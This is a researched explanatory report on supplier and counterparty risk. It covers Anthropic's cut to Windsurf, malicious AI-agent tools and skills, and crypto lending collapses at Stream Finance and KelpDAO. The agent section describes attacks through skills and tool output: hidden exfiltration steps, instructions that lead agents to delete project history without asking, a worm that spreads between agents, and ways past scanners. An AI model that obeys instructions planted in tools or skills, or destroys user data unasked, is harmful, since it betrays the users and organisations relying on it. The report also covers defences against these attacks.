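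Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access mainly because of news that OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, was buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to reserve it for customers it expected to keep. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

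The case for calling this exploitation rests on the timing. Windsurf had built its product and attracted users expecting to be able to buy Claude, and a few days was too short to arrange a full replacement. Anthropic also stood to gain, since it sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, and Windsurf users who connected their own accounts would now pay Anthropic directly.

But Anthropic turned down a customer that was willing to pay, rather than using Windsurf's dependence to demand a higher price or another concession, as a supplier would in a typical hold-up. Companies commonly refuse to supply rivals, and because capacity was limited, serving Windsurf meant having less for someone else. Whether Anthropic broke the contract depends on its notice terms, which neither company has published. On the public evidence, this looks more like an abrupt but ordinary business decision than exploitation.

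Later events fit Kaplan's explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Neither company has said how much business Windsurf lost in the meantime.

Windsurf could have reduced the damage by negotiating a longer notice period or reserving more capacity with other hosts in advance. Other hosts are only a partial safeguard because they also depend on the model's developer. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access to them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). No supplier was exploiting anyone, but customers who depended on those models needed a substitute from a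 different developer.

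## Third-party tools and skills for AI agents

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs tools to do anything else, and many owners get some of these tools from strangers. A tool supplier can do more damage than a reseller that secretly swaps one model for another, because tools often have access to the user's files, email and passwords. The reseller's customers mostly just get worse answers than they paid for.

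### Tool servers and skills

A tool server is a program that lets an agent take particular actions, such as sending an email or searching a database. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a description in ordinary language. The agent's model reads these descriptions to choose a tool, then reads the tool's output.

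A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task. Its core is a text file named SKILL.md, which describes the skill's purpose, when to use it and what steps to follow (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Instructions to Exploits*). The package may also contain scripts and reference documents. If the agent judges from a skill's description that the skill would help with the current task, it loads the full instructions into its context window, which is the text the model uses to choose its next step.

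OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, relies heavily on skills. It runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and contact websites. According to VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, most users find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.

An OpenClaw skill's code runs with all the permissions the agent already has, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills. If the agent can open a folder of passwords, every skill its owner installs can open it too, without the permission request that a phone app usually has to make before reading the owner's contacts.

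A skill's text can also do harm. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions end with a mandatory "backup" step. The step looks routine, and the script it runs only uploads a file, as many legitimate scripts do, but together they send the user's finished presentation to a stranger.

Other skills never mention the harmful act. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 test skills that gave OpenClaw agents bad advice about good practice. One described the stored history of a software project as disposable clutter. When the user later asked the agent to free up disk space, it could delete that history without checking with the user. Across six models, these attacks succeeded 16% to 64% of the time, and existing scanners missed 94% of the skills.

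### The attack on ClawHub

In January 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub by uploading a single SKILL.md file, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The registry did not verify publishers' identities and had no automated scanning. Secure Blink, a security news site, dates the first wave of malicious uploads to 27–29 January.

Koi Security (2026), which sells protection against malicious software packages, then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The fakes included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 skills with names that imitated ClawHub's. The attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above the genuine ones.

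The ClawHavoc skills came with instructions to install another program first, and that program was malware. On Macs, it was malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It stole saved passwords, browser data, documents, login keys for other computers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Of the other six skills, two looked like working search tools but had a backdoor hidden in their code, and one presented as a weather tool sent the agent's own stored credentials to the attacker.

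The malware cost $1,000 a month, or about $3 for each of the campaign's 335 fake skills, and publishing was free. Publishers also had no deposit to lose, unlike the sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, who staked money on their claims.

Several groups have counted malicious skills since then, with very different results.

| Who counted | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Method |
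|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | Early February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Company audit, with a researcher checking each finding |
| Koi Security | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Just under 8% | Continued scanning |
| Snyk, cited by Zhao and colleagues | 2026 | 3,984 from ClawHub and another registry | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious content |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% | Software picked out 2,473 candidates, then manual review |

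The highest published rate of malicious skills is probably a mistake. *SoK* reports that 36.8% of ClawHub's skills were malicious. Snyk, a security company, found at least one security issue in 1,467 of ClawHub's 3,984 skills, which is also 36.8%, but a security issue can result from carelessness rather than malice.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes the work of the Chinese security company Antiy, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. Eleven days later, Koi reported a smaller number, so the two companies must have counted differently.

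The share of malicious skills fell mainly because the registry grew. Between mid-February and late April, the number of malicious skills researchers found fell by about a quarter, from 824 to 627, while the number of skills they examined rose sixfold. These audits count packages rather than victims, and the download figures are too inflated to show how many people installed a malicious skill.

### What scanning caught

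OpenClaw's founder quickly added a way for users to report skills. Days later, the project announced that VirusTotal would scan everything on ClawHub. Verma (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* that ClawHub automatically approves skills the scan marks as safe and puts warnings on suspicious ones. VirusTotal repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

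By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, another scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and a tool from NVIDIA looks for instructions that give an agent dangerous powers. A language model then issues a verdict based on the results. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, examined the results for 67,453 skills. All three scanners flagged the same skill only 0.69% of the time. Of the 206 skills that received a malicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and NVIDIA's tool 14.

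Those figures can't show which scanner was right, because the verdict depends on the scans. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, therefore had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look. The scanner that caught the most uses a language model, and it also flagged about 19% of the skills the reviewers considered fine. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so the rates for the whole registry may differ.

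Even the best of these rates would make automatic removal impractical. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner that catches 61% of malicious skills and flags 19% of honest ones would flag 61 malicious skills and about 1,880 honest ones, or roughly 31 honest skills for every malicious one. Someone has to review the flagged skills, and ClawHub nearly doubled in size between March and June, from 33,399 listings to 65,175.

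Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, so users could not rely on ratings to judge most skills. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of powerful access, such as running commands or using the network.

Later audits found attackers adapting to the scanners. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill containing a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits. Two other skills manipulated the agent's actions to make money for their authors. One used affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, and the other used front-running, which normally means trading ahead of an order one knows is coming. Users might never notice either if the agent still completes their task.

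*MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub. Zhao and colleagues' April snapshot, taken more than two months after scanning began, contained 627 malicious skills, 552 of them from two publishers. ClawHub kept growing despite the attack, but the clean-up took months. By 15 July, it no longer listed any of those 552, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there, all with warning labels.

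### A mail tool that changed sides

A perfect check at first upload would have stopped the ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious from the start, but not postmark-mcp, an email tool whose early versions were harmless.

Postmark is a service for sending email, and its owner publishes an MCP server that lets AI assistants send email through it. A developer with no connection to the company copied that server's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Koi Security, which discovered the fraud, the first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. The Hacker News (2025) reported it as the first malicious MCP server discovered in actual use.

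It is unclear how much trust the developer had earned. Koi describes a tool that programmers used every day and recommended to colleagues. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September, only two days before the change. If that is correct, users probably relied more on Postmark's name than on the developer's record.

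The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have leaked, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, which may include copies that nobody used. Even a few leaked emails could have been harmful, since they included invoices and password-reset links.

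Free tools are especially open to this kind of betrayal. A provider who cares only about money has no reason to protect future business unless honest service earns something, and a free tool earns nothing. Its developer needs another reason to stay honest, such as conscience, a good reputation in other work or fear of prosecution. A dishonest developer also has a reason to wait for more users, because a tool with 1,500 users exposes fifteen times as many mailboxes as one with 100.

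### Reaching agents that never chose the provider

Users of postmark-mcp chose to install it, but many programs also contain packages that their users have never heard of. In early 2026, an attacker obtained the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a package that many programs use to contact websites, and released a malicious version on npm. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that the malicious version reached OpenClaw installations, which depended on Axios. Vetting the maintainer's character would not have helped, because the maintainer was also a victim of the attack.

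A bad tool can also spread harm through its output. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an attacker takes over a popular tool server. The server still returns the right data but adds hidden instructions. Some agents obey them, while others include them in a summary for a colleague's agent or a partner company. Within hours, the instructions affect agents at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another.

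Agents increasingly write the tools as well. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. If many of these tools come from the same few coding models, one model's mistake could appear in hundreds of them even without an attacker.

### A worm in the laboratory

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack could spread from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw's March 2026 version on an isolated network and infected one agent themselves. That agent then tried to infect another through a skill, a web page or a direct message.

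An attempt counted as a success only if the second agent saved the malicious instructions in its permanent settings, carried them out after a restart and passed them on in a later conversation. The researchers made 2,250 attempts, using five models and three kinds of harmful instruction, and 63% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In a separate test, they followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops between agents.

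| Route | Successful attempts | Average chain length (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Attacks by skill worked best, partly because agents that were wary of messages still followed a skill's set-up instructions. Against GLM-5, 90% of attacks by skill succeeded, compared with 39% of those by web page or message. Direct messages produced the shortest chains of agents because each agent reworded the instructions slightly, making them vaguer.

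At a success rate of 63%, an infection grows if each infected agent reaches more than about 1.6 (1/0.63) new agents before someone cleans it up. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per round and project that a worm could infect most of OpenClaw's 40,000 active installations. That projection is much weaker evidence than the trials. The researchers placed the malicious skills on the test machines in advance, so the attack did not have to get past ClawHub's scanners. The chain tests also appear to have used only MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect. Real chat channels are busier than the test channels, and a person might notice an agent asking others to change their settings.

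All of this happened in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues describe self-spreading attacks as a danger to understand before they appear in the wild. The ClawHavoc skills did not copy themselves, and each victim had to install one.

Warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. The strictest warning, which told agents never to change their own settings at someone else's request, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four of the models. Limiting the commands agents could run stopped them from carrying out the harmful instructions, but they still saved and forwarded the instructions about as often as before. Only a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that discards changes when a session ends, stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw includes one, but none of the 50 real configurations the researchers found online had it switched on.

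### Defences against a provider that turns bad

Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers of shared tools sign their releases, that registries vet tools and withdraw bad ones, and that organisations running agents treat everything a tool returns as untrusted. An agent's software would then set aside any returned text that reads like an instruction and keep a log for later investigation. No one party can protect the whole system, because even an organisation that vets its own agents carefully depends on tools and registries it does not control.

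A digital signature shows who released a package and that nobody has altered it since. It could have exposed postmark-mcp as an imitation if users had checked for Postmark's signature. It might also have blocked the malicious Axios release, unless the attacker had stolen the signing key along with the publishing credentials. A signature can't stop a publisher who turns dishonest, because the same person signs the bad version. In that case it mainly makes the publisher easier to identify, if someone has verified who holds the key. ClawHub had proposed signing but had not introduced it when Koc and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

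Scanning can catch a provider that turns malicious, but only if someone scans every new version. Koi's software flagged the altered postmark-mcp only after the tool had been copying emails for days. Users can reduce their exposure by keeping the version they have checked until someone has examined the next one, though this also delays security fixes. Neither method works well for a tool that runs on the provider's own computer, because the provider can change the tool at any time without releasing anything for users to scan.

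Narrow permissions are the best protection against tools that turn malicious after a period of good behavior, because they limit the damage before anyone detects the change. A weather tool that cannot read stored passwords cannot steal them. But many tools need dangerous permissions to do their job. An email tool has to handle email, so a sandbox around the user's files would not have stopped postmark-mcp. A rule allowing messages only to approved addresses would have stopped it, if something other than the tool enforced the rule. Such rules take effort to set up, and Zhang and colleagues cite a complaint from an OpenClaw user who gave up on approving commands because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

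Revocation, the withdrawal of a tool found to be harmful, protects people who have not yet installed it. It protects existing users only if it also disables their copies. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but as Expert Insights points out, installations that already had the bad version remained compromised. Users had to remove it themselves and change any passwords that had passed through their email.

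## The collapse of a chain of cryptocurrency lenders

A lender can't undo a bad loan the way the owner of an AI agent can delete a harmful tool, because the money has already gone. If the lender collected that money from other people, they lose it too. In November 2025, the cryptocurrency fund Stream Finance announced that an outside manager had lost $93 million of its assets. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) puts the total damage at $256.4 million. Lenders who had never held Stream's token bore about nine tenths of it.

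### Loans run by programs

People could borrow against Stream's token, xUSD, on lending markets run by smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and move it according to fixed rules. Depositors earn interest by putting money into a pool, from which others can borrow after pledging collateral, an asset worth more than the loan. Borrowers are usually anonymous and hard to sue, so the collateral is the depositors' main protection.

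Suppose a borrower pledges tokens worth $100 and borrows $80. If the tokens fall to $88, the lending program might let anyone repay the loan and take tokens worth slightly more than the repayment. This is called liquidation, and it protects depositors as long as somebody will buy the tokens. The lending program gets the tokens' price from a separate program called a price feed.

The collateral is often a claim on something else. Each xUSD was a claim on Stream's fund, and its price had risen to about $1.26 as the fund reported earnings. Another company, Elixir, issued a token called deUSD that was meant to be worth a dollar, and much of its backing was a loan to Stream. Someone who lent money against deUSD therefore depended on Elixir, Stream, and the trader to whom Stream had given $93 million.

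Many depositors also leave the choice of market to a manager, who pools their money in a vault and lends it wherever the returns look best. These depositors may not know which tokens secure their loans.

### Borrowing against the same asset again and again

Say a trader pays $100 for 100 new tokens and the issuer invests the money. The trader pledges the tokens, borrows $80 and buys 80 more. Those tokens secure a loan of $64, which buys 64 more, and so on. If the trader never stops, the tokens add up to

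100 + 80 + 64 + 51.2 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500,

and the debt comes to $400. The issuer now manages $500, although only $100 came from someone willing to bear the risk. If the market lent 90% of the collateral's value, the total would be $1,000.

If the issuer loses 17.5% of its assets, the tokens are worth $412.50. The lenders are still covered, but the trader has only $12.50 left. If it loses 25%, the tokens are worth $375, the trader has nothing and the lenders are $25 short.

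Stream's published figures suggest borrowing on this scale. The founders' later lawsuit put the $93 million at about 17.5% of assets under management, which implies a total of roughly $530 million. But the failure froze only about $160 million of deposits, according to The Defiant's *Stream Finance Starts Collecting Creditor Claims in Step Toward 'Global Resolution'*. If both figures are right, the fund held more than three times its customers' deposits, and a loss of 17.5% of its assets equaled 58% of those deposits.

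Two companies can also inflate each other's assets. If Elixir lends Stream $70 and Stream spends it on deUSD, Elixir has its $70 back and is still owed $70, while Stream has $70 in tokens. Each company's assets look $70 larger, but no new money has arrived. The real transactions were more complicated, but Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* describes Elixir as a key participant in Stream's repeated creation of xUSD and puts Elixir's exposure to Stream at $68 million, about 65% of deUSD's backing.

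### How Stream lost the money

The only detailed account of the first loss comes from a lawsuit that Stream's founders filed in a federal court in California on 8 December 2025. They had handed the business to a trader, Caleb McMeans, in January 2025. According to DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner*, the founders allege that McMeans let another trader, Ryan DeMattia, invest more than $90 million outside the blockchain, where others could not track it.

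Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply on 10 October. The founders allege that DeMattia could not repay a personal loan when the lender demanded it that day, and that he used Stream's money to cover the loss. They say he admitted on 2 November that nearly all of Stream's money was gone.

No court had ruled on these claims when the reports appeared, and the complaint says the precise facts are unclear. The founders also have an interest in blaming someone else. The Defiant's *Stream Files Lawsuit Against Operator ‘0xlaw’ Over $93 Million Loss* cites an investor in failed crypto companies who noticed that the complaint does not say whether Stream already owed depositors money when McMeans took over. McMeans said publicly that his strategies had lost nothing and that he learned of the loss only shortly before the public did.

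If the allegation against DeMattia is true, the first link in the chain was exploitation, made possible by hidden action, but if he lost the money in ordinary trades during the crash, it was bad luck or bad judgement. According to the complaint, McMeans acknowledged having no formal relationship with DeMattia, and giving him $93 million on that basis would have been reckless whatever he did with it.

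### From Stream to its lenders

Stream announced the loss on 4 November and suspended deposits and withdrawals (The Block, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals and deposits after $93 million loss disclosed*, 2025). A freeze can be fair to customers because it stops the quickest from taking everything, but this one meant that holders of xUSD could exit only by selling to one another. Within a day, the price of xUSD fell from $1.26 to as low as $0.16, according to Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance’s Collapse Exposed DeFi’s Looping Yield Bubble*. Li and Xu record a later price of $0.06.

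Lending markets that had accepted xUSD as collateral now held loans that borrowers had no financial reason to repay. Coinlive reproduces an estimate by the research group Yields and More that lenders had $285 million at stake. The largest exposures were $123.6 million at the vault manager TelosC, $68 million at Elixir, and $25.4 million at MEV Capital, another vault manager.

Outsiders disagreed widely about the size of the problem, even though the ledgers were public. Li and Xu cite a study that found only $7.6 million of public lending exposure, but it counted just one kind of loan on two lending platforms. Li and Xu searched seven blockchains and found a shortfall of $229.3 million, most of it on two small blockchains, Plume and Plasma.

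The vault managers' conduct looks more like recklessness than bad luck. Rekt News' *The Loop Contagion* quotes a well-known crypto commentator who told depositors on 28 October to withdraw from vaults exposed to xUSD and called its leverage "insanity". Bankless argues that these markets left collateral checks to managers who put returns and growth first. A manager who chases high interest attracts deposits in good months, but the depositors bear the losses in bad ones. Whether that amounts to exploitation depends on what each manager had promised, which probably varied.

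Some of the borrowing looks dishonest and not just reckless. Li and Xu found that one address connected with Stream borrowed $32 million on Plume against xUSD that it had created rather than bought. The busiest hour of borrowing against xUSD came almost eleven days before its price fell and about two weeks after the alleged loss. Nobody has established whether the people behind the address knew about the loss, but if they did, they were borrowing against collateral they knew was bad.

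### How Elixir protected its customers

Elixir had lent to Stream, and Stream held most of the supply of Elixir's token, deUSD. Elixir (2025) said on 6 November that it had already redeemed the tokens of 80% of deUSD holders, leaving Stream with roughly 90% of the supply, about $75 million. The loan to Stream made up a similar share of Elixir's remaining assets.

Elixir disabled redemptions, recorded who held the remaining tokens, and promised every holder except Stream a dollar for each deUSD. The other holders owned about $8 million of the remaining tokens (if $75 million is 90% of the supply, the other 10% is $8.3 million). Elixir could pay them from its other assets if it did not also have to pay Stream, which owed it $68 million. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Elixir shuts down deUSD after Stream Finance halt*, Elixir said Stream had decided not to repay.

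It was reasonable for Elixir to refuse to pay a debtor that wouldn't pay it, but this was less fair to people who had lent other money against deUSD, because a token that Elixir would not redeem was poor security. Inabinet reports in *Elixir Launches USDC Recovery Portal for Lenders Impacted by Stream Insolvency* that Elixir later offered lenders on two platforms about 80% of their money if they gave up all claims against it. One vault manager, K3 Capital, had accused Elixir of a coordinated fraud that Stream facilitated, but this remains an allegation. On the known facts, Elixir's main failing was to lend about 65% of its token's backing to a single borrower.

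Losses got smaller further along the chain. Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025) describes a vault that had lent against deUSD and wrote off 3.6% when its manager, MEV Capital, abandoned that market on 12 November. The vault's depositors had spread their money across many loans, so the loss was small enough to absorb.

That week, a $600 million token called USDX fell to 34 cents. Chaos Labs traces this to a probable shortfall in USDX's reserves since the crash of 10 October. Some reports treated the fall as a knock-on effect of Stream's collapse, which may have prompted holders to ask for their money but did not cause the shortfall.

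### A price that did not move

Several lending markets kept valuing xUSD at about $1.26 after its market price had collapsed. They used a fixed price feed, which reports what a token is supposed to be worth regardless of what people will pay for it.

For example, suppose a market has ten depositors who have each put in $100. It has lent $800 against 1,000 tokens priced at $1 each and holds the other $200 in cash. The tokens then fall to 20 cents, so the collateral is worth $200 and the market has lost $600. If it recognised the loss at once and shared it equally, each depositor would lose $60.

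With the feed still at $1, the loan looks healthy and every depositor's balance still reads $100. The first two to leave take the $200 in cash and lose nothing. The other eight have claims of $800 on collateral worth $200, so they lose $75 each. Li and Xu give the general rule. If *T* is total deposits, *U* the unrecognised loss and *I* the idle cash, those who stay lose

*U* / (*T* − *I*)

of every dollar, up to the whole dollar, and those who take the cash lose nothing. Here that is 600/(1,000 − 200), or 75%.

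Anyone can increase the loss by buying 250 of the fallen tokens for $50, pledging them at the official price of $1 each and borrowing the remaining $200 in cash. The borrower makes $150 by never repaying. None of the ten depositors can now withdraw their money, and their total loss has grown from $600 to $750.

In Stream's case, nearly all the borrowing came before the price fell, so the fixed feed caused harm mainly by hiding the loss. Depositors withdrew $58.6 million from the affected markets during the collapse, while others put $26.3 million into markets that had already run out of cash. The high interest rates that such markets pay may have attracted these new depositors. On Plume, the program kept charging interest to borrowers who had left, and by September 2026 it showed a debt of $1.12 billion, of which $1.05 billion was interest that nobody will pay.

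A price feed that follows the market can also harm borrowers. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC fell to about 88 cents and soon recovered. The lending platform Aave used a feed that tracked the fall, so programs sold the collateral of borrowers who would have been safe a few days later. Aave was left with only about $300,000 in bad debt. Li and Xu conclude that each type of feed protects either the platform or its borrowers and exposes the other.

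A moving feed might not have saved Stream's lenders. Someone who repays a loan for a 5% bonus makes money only if selling the collateral pushes its price down by less than about 4.8% (0.05/1.05), and few people wanted to buy xUSD at any price once withdrawals had stopped. But a moving feed would have stopped new loans against xUSD priced at $1.26 and shown depositors their losses.

### Why depositors run

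Because losses fall on the depositors who remain, every depositor has a reason to withdraw at the first rumour, even if it is probably false. Withdrawing early means giving up a little interest to avoid the risk of losing most of the deposit. An insider who withdraws first because of a loss that only insiders know about is exploiting the other depositors in the sense used here. Depositors who withdraw because of a rumour are not, since everyone accepted the same terms.

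Programs make these runs very fast. In November 2026, the founder of the stablecoin project Sky repaid $3 million to a lending pool that had been almost empty for weeks. Waiting depositors withdrew all of it in 24 seconds (Wise, 2026, *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds*).

A run can also reach markets that never accepted the bad token. After a token called msUSD failed in June 2026, vaults under one manager lost 65% of their deposits within ten days, although only one of the vaults had any exposure to it. Li and Xu explain that depositors knew their manager was in trouble but could not tell how far the damage went. A vault pays departing depositors from whichever markets still have cash, so sound markets also run out of cash, and borrowers there pay sharply higher interest on loans unrelated to the failure.

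### A theft that took the same route

The attack on KelpDAO in April 2026 spread losses in much the same way, but there is no doubt about how it started. KelpDAO issued rsETH, a token that is a claim on ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It locked some rsETH in an account on Ethereum and issued matching copies on other blockchains. When someone destroyed copies on another blockchain, software called a bridge sent a message to Ethereum, and the account released the same number of tokens.

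At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, an attacker sent a forged message. Kelp's set-up needed only one verifier to confirm the message, and once that verifier approved it, the account released 116,500 rsETH. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) records that the account's balance dropped from 116,723 to 223 rsETH. Kelp froze the receiving address in time to block a second theft of 40,000 rsETH.

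The stolen tokens were worth about $292 million and made up about 18% of the supply, as Delphi Digital points out. Selling them all would have made the price collapse. The attacker instead pledged 89,567 of them as collateral on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, mostly in tokens that represent ether. Because the attacker had no reason to repay the loan, Aave's depositors had in effect bought stolen tokens.

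The type of price feed made no difference here, because the attacker borrowed while rsETH was still trading normally and a feed that followed the market would have reported the same value. The forgery was theft, and depending on a single verifier was reckless. Kelp and LayerZero, the company behind the bridge technology, each blamed the other for that choice, according to Parameter (2026). Aave's depositors were mostly unlucky, although they had put their money in a pool that accepted rsETH as collateral.

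Depositors rushed to withdraw ether before anyone could assign them a share of the loss, and the pool was soon empty. Two days after the theft, Aave had less than $20 of idle ether on each of the five blockchains it examined. Some depositors who could not withdraw apparently borrowed stablecoins against their ether instead. A depositor with $100 of trapped ether who borrows $75 and never repays the loan has recovered three quarters of the deposit. Within hours, Aave's main stablecoin pools had run out too. Whale Alert's *KelpDAO exploit leaves ~89.5K ETH unresolved* (2026) reports that the value held on Aave fell by a third in 72 hours.

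A reserve stops a cascade only if its owners can't withdraw it once they see a loss coming. Aave pays some depositors to cover losses if they occur, and these depositors had set aside about 23,500 ether, worth $54 million, for the main pool. By 20 April, the owners of 80% of it had given notice of withdrawal. The incident report recommended locking the fund before the 20-day notice period ended.

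### What stopped the losses

Aave limited how much rsETH its main pool would accept. The stolen tokens reached that limit at 17:50, fifteen minutes after the theft, and Li and Xu credit it with stopping the borrowing there within minutes. Aave's emergency team began freezing rsETH only about an hour later. It then cut interest rates on ether loans so that borrowers with no connection to the theft could afford to keep them, and blocked new loans against ether to protect the stablecoin pools.

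The rival platform Morpho was barely affected. It keeps each type of collateral in a separate market, and its chief executive put its exposure at about $1 million in two markets, according to The Defiant (2026). Separate markets also protected depositors from Stream's losses if their vaults had not lent against xUSD or deUSD. But the people in an affected market bear the whole loss, whereas a shared pool spreads it across everyone, usually leaving each person with a smaller share.

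The losses passed along Stream's chain of lenders until they reached people who had lent their own money and owed nothing to anyone else. Inabinet reports in *Bankrupt Yield Fund 'Stream Finance' Commences Liquidation Process* that Stream was silent for about six months, then announced that a new company would gather and distribute what was left. It later began to collect creditors' claims.

Li and Xu valued the losses in both cases as of 10 September 2026.

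| Who lost | Stream's xUSD | KelpDAO's rsETH |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors in lending markets | $229.3 million | $195.3 million |
| Holders of the token | $25.6 million | None |
| Everyone else | $1.5 million | None |

The Stream figures are based on the price of xUSD on that date, so they would fall if the new company recovered a substantial sum. As of November, Li and Xu had found no evidence that Stream's victims had been compensated.

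In the KelpDAO case, Aave's governing body voted on 6 May to seize all 89,567 stolen rsETH that the attacker had pledged as collateral. The tokens were then returned to Kelp's locked account or destroyed. This restored the backing of rsETH on other blockchains, so its holders were made whole, but it returned no ether to Aave's depositors. DeFi United, a rescue effort led by Aave, had been gathering pledges since April, but the whole deficit was still on Aave's books in September.

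Nobody had reduced depositors' balances to reflect the missing ether, so it was still undecided who would bear the loss. Compared with the deposits Aave reported in April, the missing ether came to about 2% of the pool on Ethereum and 21% of the much smaller pool on the Arbitrum blockchain. Depositors can withdraw in full whenever the pool has enough ether available, but unless someone covers the shortfall, the last depositors to withdraw from the Arbitrum pool will bear a loss equal to about a fifth of its deposits.
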